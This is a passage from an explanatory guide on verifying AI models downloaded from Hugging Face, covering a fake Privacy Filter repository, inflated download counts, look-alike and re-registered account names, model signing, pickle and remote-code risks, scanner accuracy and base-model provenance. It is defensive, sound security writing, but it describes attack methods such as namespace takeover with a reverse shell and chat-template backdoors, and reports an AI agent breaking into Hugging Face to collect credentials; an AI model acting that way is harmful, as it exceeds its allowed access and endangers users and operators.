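Many or most of the 244,000 requests probably came from the attackers, so the figure is not a count of victims. People who downloaded the files were harmed only if they also ran one of the scripts, and the theft worked only on Windows. The number of people who ran one on Windows is unknown and could be a handful or many thousands.

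The evidence about who was responsible is weaker than The Hacker News (2026) suggests. HiddenLayer found only that one of the attackers' domains had also served malware connected to an earlier campaign involving ValleyRAT, a remote-control program that The Hacker News links to a Chinese hacking group. HiddenLayer called the attack and that campaign "possibly linked". The Hacker News correctly reported that the inflation was suspected, but it also called the attack a new way of spreading ValleyRAT, although the fake Privacy Filter installed a different program.

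### What a signal is worth when attackers can buy it

A likelihood ratio measures how much a signal should change the odds that a repository is harmless. It is the chance that a harmless repository shows the signal, divided by the chance that a malicious one does. Multiplying the odds before seeing the signal by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it. A ratio of 50 is strong reassurance, a ratio of 1 means the signal provides no evidence, and a ratio below 1 is a warning.

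In an invented example, 100,000 new repositories each offer a copy of a well-known model. 99,000 are harmless and 1,000 are malicious, so the odds that a random one is harmless are 99 to 1. A repository counts as popular if it reaches 100,000 downloads in its first week. 5% of the harmless repositories do, but only 0.1% of the malicious ones do so without cheating, because users soon report them.

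If no attacker buys downloads, the likelihood ratio is 0.05 / 0.001 = 50. The odds that a popular repository is harmless are then 99 × 50 = 4,950 to 1, so a cautious user would be right to prefer popular repositories.

Now suppose that a share b of attackers buy enough downloads to pass the threshold. The likelihood ratio becomes

LR = 0.05 / (b + (1 − b) × 0.001)

| Attackers who buy downloads | Likelihood ratio | Malicious share of popular repositories |
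|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 1 in 4,951 |
| 1% | 4.5 | 1 in 451 |
| 4.9% | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 50% | 0.1 | About 1 in 11 |

A high download count loses nearly all its value as evidence that a model is safe when one attacker in twenty buys downloads. If half of attackers do, a popular repository is about nine times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random. This happens without any change in the harmless repositories, and a user who learned to trust high counts before attackers began buying downloads could not tell from the counts alone that they had become less reliable.

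Looking at more popularity figures doesn't solve this, because the figures aren't independent. An attacker who buys downloads can buy likes at the same time, and both may help the repository to trend. A user who multiplies the ratios for downloads, likes and trending as if they were independent would therefore overstate the evidence for trust. For a repository like Open-OSS/privacy-filter, the three signals together were hardly better than one.

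The invented numbers are for new copies of famous models, which attackers have a clear reason to fake. Popularity is stronger evidence when the model maker's own website links to the repository, because few attackers can arrange that. Download counts also help users choose between models they already know to be genuine, although makers may inflate those counts too.

### Signals that cost more to fake

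A good signal is easy for an honest publisher to produce and hard for an attacker to fake. OpenAI can link to a model from its official website, but an attacker would have to break into the site to add a link. Such a link shows that the model is authentic, which is what download counts show least reliably.

A long public history is also harder for attackers to fake than a high download count. A fake can collect 244,000 downloads in a day, but if a repository has been online for two years and its maker has answered bug reports and fixed the bugs, an attacker would have had to maintain it and avoid detection all that time. The exception is an attacker who takes over an old account and inherits its history. A saved record of download counts helps here because it shows whether a large total built up over months or appeared overnight.

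Work that other people build on a model can also be good evidence, if those people can be identified. A known company risks its reputation when it names the model in its product documentation. The number of derived models on the hub is weaker evidence because uploading one is free. Lambert and Brand found that a spike in derived models in June 2024 was mostly spam, even after they removed those with five downloads or fewer.

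Independent tests of a model's quality are harder to fake than its popularity. Shire and Kim published checksums of their test sets so that anyone can confirm the prompts haven't changed since. A maker could still train a detector on those public prompts to raise its score, which is one reason to test models on private data as well.

A private test can be small. With a budget of 50 questions per model, Kahana and colleagues found, on average, one of the three or four best models in a family. They asked every model the same questions so that none got easier ones. They dropped all but 100 models after the first round, because a few questions were enough to show that most of the uploads were poor or broken.

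Someone choosing between five guard models could run them all on the same 200 attacks and 200 harmless messages from their own users. A measured false alarm rate of 5% would then have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a model that flags 5% of harmless messages from one that flags 20%, but not from one that flags 6%.

An attacker who has never seen these prompts cannot prepare a model for them specifically. The attacker can still supply an accurate model with a malicious script beside it, so the test should run on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or customer data. Anyone who tried the fake Privacy Filter on their everyday Windows laptop could have had their saved passwords stolen during the test.

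## Confirming who published a model

A private test shows how well a guard model works but not where its files came from. A model's address on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name, as in `openai/privacy-filter`. Two accounts can use the same model name, so only the account name indicates the publisher. The account name is weak evidence on its own, because anyone can register an unclaimed one.

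### From the maker's website to a fixed revision

The safest check starts outside the hub, in a place that the maker controls:

1. Open the maker's own website and find the page that announces the model. Type the address or use a saved one, since a search result may lead to an imitation.
2. Follow that page's link to the hub. A link in the other direction proves nothing, and the fake Privacy Filter's card linked to OpenAI's real documentation.
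3. Compare the account name with the one in the code that will load the model, character by character. A capital I, a lower-case l and the digit 1 look the same in many fonts, so it is better to let a program compare them.
4. Check the organisation's page for a verified badge, and see what else it has published and for how long.
5. Copy the 40-character commit identifier, also called the commit hash, and use it in every download.
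6. Compare the hashes of the downloaded files with the maker's. If the maker publishes none, use those on the hub.

A small team may have no official website. The CyberSecQwen-4B team introduced its model in a blog post on Hugging Face itself. In such cases, finding the account name in a second place, such as a paper or the team's code repository, helps because an attacker would then have to control both places.

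The badge in step 4 shows that an organisation controls a particular web domain. When *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* examined the hub in 2023, so few organisations had a badge that users could infer almost nothing from its absence. A missing badge is still poor evidence that an account is fake. Hugging Face's *Advanced Security* ties the badge to a setting on the paid Team and Enterprise plans, so a genuine hobbyist will not have one. In a forum thread, *Organization domain name denied even though I am from that organization*, an employee of a research company reported that the hub had approved a badge for one of the company's two accounts but refused the other. A badge is useful evidence if the domain is the maker's real one, but a program that downloads a model by name never displays the badge.

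Step 5, known as pinning a revision, is needed because a program that asks for a model only by name gets whatever version is newest. These two commands download one version and then check it:

```
hf download openai/privacy-filter --revision COMMIT
hf cache verify openai/privacy-filter --revision COMMIT \
   --fail-on-missing-files --fail-on-extra-files
```

A file hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents, and any change to the file gives a different code. With SHA-256, a common method, adding a full stop to "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" changes the hash from d7a8fbb3… to ef537f25…. According to Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, the second command above compares local files with the hub's checksums and exits with an error if any differ. An automated deployment can use that error to stop. Without the two flags, the command only warns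 about missing or extra files.

Comparing a downloaded file's checksum with the one listed on the hub detects damaged downloads and later changes on the user's disk. It does not detect a fake repository, because the files there match their own checksums. It also relies on the security of the hub's servers. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face and collected cloud and cluster credentials from the company's internal systems, though Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models. An attacker able to replace a file on the hub might also be able to replace its checksum, but hashes that the maker publishes elsewhere would still reveal the change.

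### Look-alike names

Typosquatting means registering a name that people will mistake for a better-known one. It was a problem for software package registries before model hubs. *TypoSmart* (2025), a study of several registries, traces the problem in both to naming rules that let anyone take an unused name. Its Hugging Face example is `qooqle-bert/bert-base-uncased`, which differs by two letters from the address of Google's BERT model.

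Levenshtein distance, a common measure of similarity between names, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one name into the other. It is 2 for `qooqle-bert` and `google-bert`. *Typosquatting in Package Managers* (2025) describes an analysis for PyPI, the main Python registry, in which 18 of 40 past typosquats were within two edits of their targets. A rule that blocked such names at registration would have missed the other 22. It would also have missed the account behind the fake Privacy Filter, Open-OSS, whose name is four edits from `openai` even ignoring capitals. The attackers chose a plausible account name rather than a misspelt one, and copied the model name exactly.

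Researchers from Beijing University of Technology and Huazhong University of Science and Technology looked for squatted names across Hugging Face and presented their results in June 2025. They compared model names with those of the 100 most-downloaded models and dataset names with those of the top 100 trending datasets. They also examined organisation names.

| | Number examined | Squatting names found | Share with signs of bad intent |
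|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1,020,755 | 1,574 | 10.4% (suspicious and harmful characteristics) |
| Datasets | 219,812 | 625 | 42.2% (intentional impersonation, based on a sample) |
| Organisations | 127,011 | 302 | 4.8% (explicit malicious intent) |

The study calls all 1,574 models potentially malicious, but only about 164, or roughly one in 6,200 of the models examined, showed suspicious or harmful characteristics. Many of the others may be innocent, since people who fine-tune a famous model often give the result a similar name. However, the study only looked for imitations of 100 popular models. Few security models are that popular, and a new release such as Privacy Filter would not have had time to join the list before the fake appeared.

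Automatic detection also has to separate innocent names from malicious ones. SpellBound, a 2020 system described in *Typosquatting in Package Managers*, looks for packages with names similar to a popular package's and unusual download patterns. It wrongly flagged 0.5% of packages. On a hub with 2.9 million models, that rate would produce about 14,500 false alarms to review. Attackers can also manipulate the download counts that such a system uses.

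A fake account can also have exactly the right name. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* warns of users who register names "exactly matching" known companies, which is possible when the company has not yet joined the hub. Readers can detect such an account by checking whether the company's own website links to it, but not by checking the spelling of its name.

### Account names that change hands

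An account name on a model hub can change owners after a developer has written it into a program. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a report from Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, showed that when an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the name again. The new owner can then upload a model under the old model name, and every program that still uses that address will download the new files.

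Whether users get any warning depends on what happened to the original model:

- If the maker deleted the model with the account, requests for it fail with a "not found" error (code 404) until someone re-registers the name. Users have a chance to notice.
- If the maker first transferred the model to another account, the hub redirects requests from the old address to the new one (code 307). Programs keep working, so nobody has a reason to update the address. When an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and the attacker's files arrive instead.

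The second case is more dangerous because there is never an interruption. This can easily happen when one company buys another, moves its models and closes the old account.

Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. They found models in Vertex AI that Google still listed as verified although their authors' accounts no longer existed. The verification meant only that a model would run on the service. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell, a program that connects back to the attacker and accepts commands. Deploying the model through Vertex AI gave them access to the container running it. The same method worked in Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they obtained the permissions of the machine that served the model. They also found thousands of open-source projects on GitHub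 that referred to reusable names, some only in default settings or example notebooks.

Hugging Face already knew that an account's former name could be taken over. By October 2023, the security company Legit Security had taken over `sberbank-ai`, the former name of the `ai-forever` account, whose models had more than 250,000 downloads in total. According to Legit Security's *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted*, Hugging Face replied that it had an internal mechanism to protect popular names, but it blocked this one by hand only after the report. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported Hugging Face's statement that it automatically retired the old names of the most popular models, whereas Security Boulevard's *Legit Discovers AI Jacking Vulnerability in Popular Hugging Face AI Platform* (2023) describes a manual blocklist and adds that Hugging Face declined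 to introduce a general retirement rule like GitHub's.

In either form, the protection did not cover a name with a quarter of a million downloads, so the maker of a little-known cybersecurity model should not count on it. Saraf and Balassiano discussed the problem with Hugging Face and wrote in September 2025 that the risk still existed. Google has responded by scanning daily for models whose authors have disappeared and preventing users from deploying them. Both sets of findings come from demonstrations in which researchers carried out real takeovers, not from known attacks on users. The researchers' companies both sell products that address such risks.

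Hugging Face recommends pinning a revision, which stops the attack. The attacker's repository does not contain the original commit, so a request for that commit fails instead of returning the wrong files. Pinning a tag such as `v1.0` does not protect users, because the new owner can create a tag with the same name. Users should also replace any address that redirects with its destination. For important systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning the model and then keeping a copy in storage that the company controls, so that the systems no longer depend on the account.

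### Re-uploads that keep the maker's card

An account called hybridfree hosts a copy of Foundation-Sec-8B with the original model card, which names Cisco as the developer and lists Cisco employees' email addresses for questions. The scikit-plots copy of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b also keeps the original card, in which OpenAI refers to "our harmony response format". The two copies had only 25 and 15 downloads in a month, respectively.

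Such copies are normal. Hugging Face has a "Duplicate this model" option on its repository pages, and its *Next Steps* explains that the copy keeps the original model name by default. People copy a model in case the original is removed, or to have a version they can modify. Copying is usually lawful if the copy includes the notices and agreements that the model's licences require.

A model card copied unchanged can mislead readers about where the files come from. On the hybridfree page, Cisco's sample code loads the model from Cisco's account, `fdtn-ai`, while the code that the hub generates loads it from hybridfree, so users may download from different publishers depending on which instructions they follow. The family tree also omits both original security models. It shows Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as the base of the hybridfree copy and `openai/gpt-oss-20b` as the base of the scikit-plots copy.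 This is probably because the copied metadata still lists the original's base model, so the hub places the copy beside the original instead of below it.

The maker's badge and website link apply to the maker's own account, not to a re-upload under another account. The maker's later corrections don't reach the copy unless the re-uploader adds them, and the re-uploader can change the files at any time. Users also can't match versions by commit, because Hugging Face's duplication function reduces the model's whole history to a single new commit.

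File hashes can still identify an exact copy. If every file in the re-upload has the same hash as the corresponding file in a known version of the original, and there are no extra files, the two are identical. Comparing only the weights is not enough, because the scripts and templates may differ. Someone who can make the full comparison could normally download the original instead, so it is most useful when the maker has withdrawn the model and the user has kept its hashes. Hashes cannot match a quantised copy to the original, because conversion changes the weights file. Showing that such a copy descends from the original requires comparing the weights themselves.

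### How model signing works

Hashes show that two sets of files are the same, but the user still needs a trustworthy source for the first set. A signature supplies one. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Signing and checking a model take four steps:

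1. The maker's software hashes every file in the model's folder and writes the file names and hashes in a list, the manifest.
2. It signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the maker has. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but cannot produce one.
3. The maker ties the key to an identity, so that users know whose key it is.
4. Before loading the model, the user's software hashes the files again, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature and the identity.

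One signature covers the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer. It sits in a separate file, often called `model.sig`, so signing the model doesn't require changing it.

For the third step, a maker can publish a public key on its website or use a certificate from an authority that its customers already trust. A newer method uses Sigstore, a free signing service, so the maker doesn't have to guard a key for years. The maker logs in with an existing account, such as company email. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate linking the signing key to that identity, and a public log records the signature. Someone who steals the maker's login can sign a model in the maker's name, but the signature appears in the log, where the maker can find it. *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* therefore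 advises signers to watch the log for uses of their identity.

### One changed file

Suppose a company signs a guard model consisting of three files. An attacker obtains a copy, edits the chat template so that the model sees only the first line of each message, and passes the result on. The hashes below are invented and shortened:

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the user's copy |
|---|---|---|
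| `model.safetensors` | 9f2c… | 9f2c… |
| `config.json` | 41ab… | 41ab… |
| `chat_template.jinja` | c07e… | 5d13… |

The weights are genuine, and the guard would still do well on one-line test prompts. But the third hash doesn't match, so verification fails for the whole model. An attacker who understands the system would try something else:

| Attacker's next move | Result of verification |
|---|---|
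| Put the new hash, 5d13…, in the manifest | Fails, because the maker's signature covers the old manifest |
| Sign the new manifest with the attacker's own key | Fails only if the user has specified the maker's identity or key |
| Delete the signature | Nothing to verify, so the user's software must refuse unsigned models |
| Supply an older version that the maker did sign | Passes, even if the maker has since fixed a fault in it |

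The second row of this table is the easiest to get wrong. A program that merely checks for a valid signature would accept the attacker's, so the user has to tell it whose signature to expect:

```
model_signing verify MODEL_FOLDER --signature model.sig \
   --identity "IDENTITY" --identity_provider "PROVIDER"
```

The signer's identity should come from the maker's website, because an attacker could write any identity in a copied model card. IBM's *Signature verification* gives the address used to sign its Granite models and the login service that verifies that address. It also tells users to check that no files have been added or removed. Verification would therefore also fail if an attacker only added a malicious `loader.py` to a signed folder, unless the user had told the tool to ignore that file.

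### Signing on the hubs

The tools are ready to use, but few model makers have adopted them. Version 1.0 of the signing software came out in 2025. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* credits the work to a collaboration with OpenSSF, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. The standard format followed on 25 June 2025, and the software had reached version 1.1.1 by May 2026. HiddenLayer reports that NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the format. IBM still calls its own signing experimental and warns that future changes may break existing checks.

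Few repositories on Hugging Face include a signature file, so a user who accepted only signed models would have to reject nearly all of them. Users also have to check signatures themselves, because `hf cache verify` compares files with the hub's checksums, not the maker's signature. For most security models, a link from the maker's website and a pinned revision are still the best available evidence of origin.

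### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone in control of a particular identity signed these exact files and that the files haven't changed since. It doesn't show that the signer made the model. In the instructions for *model-signing 1.1.1*, for example, the reader downloads and signs `bert-base-uncased`, which Google trained. Someone re-uploading Foundation-Sec-8B could sign it the same way, and the signature would be valid for that person's identity.

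A signature also doesn't show that the model behaves well. If an attacker poisoned the training data, or changed the weights before the maker signed them, the signature covers the compromised model. The maker may have signed a detector that misses half of all attacks, or a repository with an unsafe script. Maruseac and colleagues hope to add details such as training data sources to the signed record. That would show what the maker claimed about the data, but the claim could still be false.

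A company can sign a model itself even when the maker does not. Its security team checks the publisher once, scans and tests the files, copies them to internal storage and signs the copy with the company's own key. Each server then verifies that signature before loading the model. Signing does not correct a mistake in the first check, but files altered later will not load, whether they were changed through the hub account, in internal storage or on one server.

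## Checking files for code that runs on loading

A valid signature shows who released the files, but not what they do when a program opens them. Loading a model can run code in the weights file, if its format allows this, or in the repository's Python files. The model card may also include instructions to run a script, as the fake Privacy Filter's card did.

### Pickle, model code and safetensors

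Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, saves weights in it by default. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object. Most of them put numbers or text in place, but some import a function already installed on the machine and call it with values from the file. A harmless model may need these calls to rebuild its layers, but an attacker can use them to run system commands as soon as someone opens the file. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* advises people not to use pickle at all, while accepting that it "isn't going anywhere soon".

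A repository can also include its own Python code. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, has built-in code for common designs such as Llama, but a model with a new kind of layer needs code that the library lacks. Users allow this code to run by setting `trust_remote_code=True`. The code then has the same access to their files and passwords as any other program they start. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%.

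The safetensors format holds only arrays of numbers and a short index of their names, shapes and positions. It contains no instructions, so it removes the risk from pickle. It doesn't protect against Python files stored beside the weights or a script that the model card recommends, and the weights can still produce harmful behaviour.

Pickle remains common even in new releases. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 monthly downloads. It found pickle files in 929 (9.3%), including repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

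### Five choices, in order

Someone deploying a security model can reduce the risk with these choices, starting with the most useful:

1. Use safetensors weights.
2. Refuse remote code, or read it at a fixed revision before allowing it.
3. Load the model first on an isolated machine, without credentials or network access.
4. Read the chat template.
5. Scan the files.

Scanning comes last because it is the least reliable. But most scanners don't run the files, so a user can scan them before first loading the model.

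### Choosing the weights format

Some repositories hold the same weights in both pickle and safetensors formats. In Transformers, the option `use_safetensors=True` makes loading fail if there is no safetensors file, rather than silently falling back to pickle.

If a model is available only as a pickle file, PyTorch's `weights_only=True` setting limits what the file can create to arrays and a few simple types. Restrictions like this can block harmless models. PickleBall, a research tool that permits only the functions a given library needs, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models in its developers' tests. Users can also convert the weights to safetensors on an isolated machine and move only the new file to other systems.

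A format that avoids pickle can still be unsafe. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examines the formats used by Keras, a deep-learning library, and Skops, a tool for saving smaller models. Both formats describe a whole model in JSON, a plain-text data format. The paper reports six previously unknown flaws in the two projects, each of which let a model file run an attacker's code. The developers have since released fixes, which protect only people who update. Less can go wrong with Safetensors because it stores arrays and leaves the description of the model to other files.

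### Whether Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning needs remote code

Reputable publishers also ask users for permission to run remote code. On Hugging Face, Cisco's model card for Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning gives a command for running the model with vLLM, a program that serves language models to many users at once. The command includes the option `--trust-remote-code` without explanation.

The model probably doesn't need this option, because it uses the standard Llama 3.1 architecture, which vLLM already supports. Cisco's Transformers example on the same card leaves the option out, and so does the vLLM command that the hub generates for the page.

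A user can check any model by looking for Python files in the repository and for an `auto_map` field in `config.json`, which points Transformers to custom code. An even simpler check is to load the model without `trust_remote_code=True`. If the model needs custom code, loading normally stops with an error message to that effect.

The option has no effect while a repository has no custom code, but it may stay in a company's start-up script for years. Cisco's command also doesn't pin a revision, so if an attacker took over the account and added Python code, every server using the command could run it at the next restart. Without the option, vLLM would not run that code.

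Siddiq and colleagues read several hundred developer discussions about this permission and found that people often confuse allowing the code to run with fixing a revision, which only sets the version of the code a program gets. Other developers thought they were only allowing the library to read metadata. The code examples on model cards don't include a warning that the permission lets code run.

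If a model does need its own code, someone should read that code at the exact commit the company will use. Often only some of the Python files need reading. Of the 128,487 that Siddiq and colleagues collected from five hubs, 67,009 could run during loading. A reader can start with the files named in `auto_map` and follow their imports. Code that defines a model's layers rarely needs to open network connections, start other programs or read files outside the model's folder. If `auto_map` points to code in a different repository, the user also has to pin that repository's commit with the `code_revision` option.

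### Loading on an isolated machine

Isolation limits the damage from anything the first two choices miss. The safest place for a first test is a virtual machine that holds no passwords, access tokens or customer data and cannot reach the internet or the company's network. The user downloads the model elsewhere, copies it in, tests it and then deletes the virtual machine.

In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) loaded and ran 145,000 models from three hubs, recorded each one's requests to the operating system, and identified 41 as malicious. One collected account details and environment variables, which often hold passwords, and sent them to outside servers. Another tried to give an outsider remote control of the machine. Neither could have reached its operator without a network connection.

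The test should include running the model as well as loading it, because 19 of the 41 did nothing harmful until someone ran the model. At this stage, a user could run the private test set described earlier.

Containers, which package a program with the software it needs, are a common alternative to virtual machines, but they don't isolate a model by default. The Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning page offers a ready-made Docker command for another serving program, SGLang. It passes the user's Hugging Face access token into the container and gives it access to the user's download cache. Downloading a public model doesn't require a token. A stricter command for a first test would be:

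```
docker run --rm --network none \
   -v "$PWD/model:/model:ro" IMAGE python test.py
```

This turns off the network and lets the container read the model's folder but not change it. `IMAGE` stands for a container image that already holds the loading software and the test script. A virtual machine is still safer because a container shares the core of the host's operating system.

A model that behaves well in isolation may still be malicious, because its code may wait for a certain date or input, or work only on another operating system. Most of the restrictions are therefore worth keeping in production. A guard model can work without internet access or anyone's passwords.

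### Reading the chat template

The chat template runs every time the model answers. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that altered templates can change a model's behaviour without the hub's scanners flagging them.

The best check is to compare the model's chat template with the one in the original maker's repository, especially for quantised copies, which usually come from someone else. GGUF files store the template in the same file as the weights, so the user needs a tool that displays the file's metadata. If the templates differ and the publisher hasn't explained why, the user can supply the maker's version instead, which most serving programs allow.

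### What the hub scans for

Hugging Face scans every file at each commit. As of October 2025, Siddiq and colleagues list these tools:

| Tool | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| ClamAV | Known malware of any kind |
| PickleScan | Suspicious imports in pickle files |
| TruffleHog | Passwords and keys published by accident |
| Protect AI's Guardian | Unsafe code in pickle, Keras and other model files |
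| JFrog's scanner | Malicious behaviour in model files |

VirusTotal (2025), a malware-analysis service, announced its own collaboration with the hub that month. The Cisco team behind Foundation-Sec also supplies the hub's updated ClamAV scanning, according to GIXtools' *Cisco teams with Hugging Face for AI model anti-malware*.

A missing badge does not mean that a file has passed its scan. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that the scan may be pending or may have failed. Qin and colleagues found 9,544 pickle files in popular repositories, of which 685 had no valid scan result.

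These tools also largely miss the code in Python files. Siddiq and colleagues ran ClamAV, PickleScan and two similar scanners on the repositories with custom code, and none reported anything in the parts that run on loading. Such scanners mainly inspect saved model files, so this result doesn't show that the code was harmless.

Digregorio and colleagues tested the hub's labels, with permission, by uploading working attacks based on the six flaws they had found, several weeks after the flaws became public. The hub labelled three of the files "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and one scan never finished. The two "Safe" files were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported. The hub also labelled two harmless Keras files "Unsafe". The test was small, and the scanners may have improved since 2025. But scanning can give users false reassurance. In the researchers' survey, 39 of 53 experienced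 users said they would feel more comfortable loading models from a hub that scans them.

### Missed files and false alarms

The best recent measurements come from Qin and colleagues, who are academics, and from Ali and Case, who work at a university and a non-profit foundation. Neither team appears to sell scanning, but each built its own scanner and compared it with others.

The first three columns of figures in the table below come from a study by Qin and colleagues, which used 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle-based files. The last column gives the share of Ali and Case's 41 malicious models that each scanner missed.

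| Scanner | Files it could read | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged | Missed, of the 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% | 44% |
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% | 71% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% | 20% |
| ModelAudit | – | – | – | 7% |
| DITTO (Qin and colleagues) | 100% | 0% | 0.7% | – |

PickleScan's results, 0% and 44%, look contradictory. One reason for the difference is that Qin and colleagues calculated error rates only from files a scanner could read, and PickleScan could not read at least seven of the 92 malicious files. Counting unreadable files as misses would roughly double ModelScan's error rate, to 17%. Another reason is that Ali and Case selected the 41 models with their own tool, so by definition it missed none of them and no other scanner could do better.

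Results also depend on how researchers run the tools. Fickling flagged only 2 of 84 malicious files in one of Ali and Case's tests. Qin and colleagues' benchmark includes 83 of the same files, and Fickling flagged 82 of them there.

Even the definition of a malicious file varies. Ali and Case's tool raised no false alarms on 252 harmless files but missed 37 of the 84 malicious ones. Of those 37, 23 did nothing harmful when run, and most of the 23 only printed a message. A scanner that reads the file would count the hidden instruction as an attack, but a tool that checks for damage would not.

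False alarms are common because harmless models use some of the same functions as attacks. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files that the hub had labelled "unsafe" in their sample of popular repositories and found all of them harmless. Most were versions of YOLO, an image-recognition model, that used a general-purpose Python function to rebuild their layers. JFrog, which sells scanning, advertises a 96% reduction in false positives, but Digregorio and colleagues found that JFrog's scanner flagged two of their four harmless Keras files.

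### How many models are malicious

All 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found were on Hugging Face, among 105,000 uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026, a rate of about one in 2,600. They describe only two as real-world malware, so many of the others may have been tests or demonstrations. One of the two was online for three days and had 108 downloads before they detected it. It was presented as a language model that needed about 300 MB of weights, but the file list showed a weights file of only 10.2 kB.

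The true rate may be higher. Ali and Case also ran the four existing scanners on a subset of 10,000 models and checked every alarm by hand. They confirmed eight malicious models, or one in 1,250. Their own tool had found five of the eight.

By April 2025 Protect AI, which sells scanning, had reported unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models across 1.41 million repositories, or about 3.7%. This is more than 90 times the rate that Ali and Case found, but the two rates are not comparable because Protect AI counted everything its scanner flagged, including files that were merely suspicious.

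In the 10,000-model subset, the four scanners together flagged 565 models, 557 of which were harmless. A flagged model therefore had about a 1.4% chance of being harmful, roughly 18 times the chance for a model picked at random, so it would be unwise to ignore a flag. But finding out what a flagged pickle does takes an expert's time, and for most users it is easier to look for a safetensors version from the same maker.

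## Establishing which base model a checkpoint came from

A file that runs no code can still hold weights from a different source than the one its model card names. The source matters because a derived model is subject to its base model's licence terms and may share its faults. The usual record of the source is the card's `base_model` field, which is optional and unverified.

### What the base-model field leaves out

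According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the base-model field takes one model's name, or a list of names for a merge. The field is empty in most repositories. Jewitt and colleagues found a base-model tag on 568,496 models, or 29.6% of those on the hub in August 2025. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that fewer than 30% of models name their parent and over 60% have no documentation. An earlier paper from the same group, *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024), found that over 60% lacked information about their origins. Some models without a tag were trained from scratch and have no parent, so the share that fail to name one is smaller than 70%, but nobody knows by how much.

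*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used trained annotators to record the origins of 2,875 heavily downloaded models by hand, because the hub's metadata often omitted this information even for popular models.

When the Transformers library saves a model, it can write the starting model's name into `config.json`. Ajibode and colleagues reproduce the file of a chatbot called rockchatbot, which still has the line `"_name_or_path": "microsoft/DialoGPT-small"`. This line may instead show a folder on the trainer's computer, and anyone can edit it. The rest of the file describes the architecture, which is weak evidence of descent. OpenLLaMA, for example, has the same layer shapes as Meta's Llama, but its makers trained it independently.

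### Family trees and changing licences

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) draws family trees from the declared links among 1.86 million models. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 language model has 147 members over five generations. IBM's model has 18 direct children (five fine-tunes and 13 quantisations), and only two of the fine-tunes have children of their own. The other 128 derived models all descend from IBM's model through one of those two fine-tunes, so the declared parent of each is an intermediate model rather than IBM's.

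The licence label differed between parent and child in 14.98% of 320,065 links, or about 48,000. Most changes were from restrictive terms, such as Gemma's and Llama's, to permissive or copyleft licences. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement. Some developers may instead be labelling only their own contribution, as Cisco seems to have done with Foundation-Sec-8B, but the two motives look the same in the metadata.

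Documentation also gets thinner from one generation to the next, so models with the most ancestors tend to have the least documentation of their ancestry. A parent's model card is about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derived models have cards labelled as automatically generated.

### The Foundation-Sec tree

In April 2026, Cisco's page for Foundation-Sec-8B listed 25 derived models, all resting on Meta's Llama:

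```
Llama-3.1-8B (Meta)
└── 1,755 listed fine-tunes, including
    Foundation-Sec-8B (Cisco)
    ├── 7 fine-tunes
    ├── 2 merges
    └── 16 quantised versions
```

Each publisher has first-hand knowledge only of its own step:

| Publisher | Can attest to | Takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | How it trained Llama | The contents of text too large to read |
| Cisco | Which Llama files it started from, and its 5.1 billion tokens of security text | Meta's training |
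| A fine-tuner | Which Foundation-Sec files it used, and its own examples | Cisco's and Meta's training |
| A merger | Which models it combined, and in what proportions | The training of every model in the merge |
| A quantiser | The input files, conversion software and settings | All the training |

If someone quantises one of the seven fine-tunes, anyone using the quantised model depends on four publishers, but its card may name only the fine-tuner. A merge can also add a second line of descent unrelated to Cisco.

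The tree depends on the same field, so it leaves out copies such as hybridfree's, which name Llama as their base. Each link is a claim by the uploader, but a user can test it if both sets of weights are available.

### Why related weights stay close

Training from scratch starts with random weights, so there is no reason to expect two separately trained models to have similar weights at the same positions, even if they have the same architecture and similar abilities. Fine-tuning starts from the parent model's weights and changes most of them only slightly, so the child's weights stay close to the parent's.

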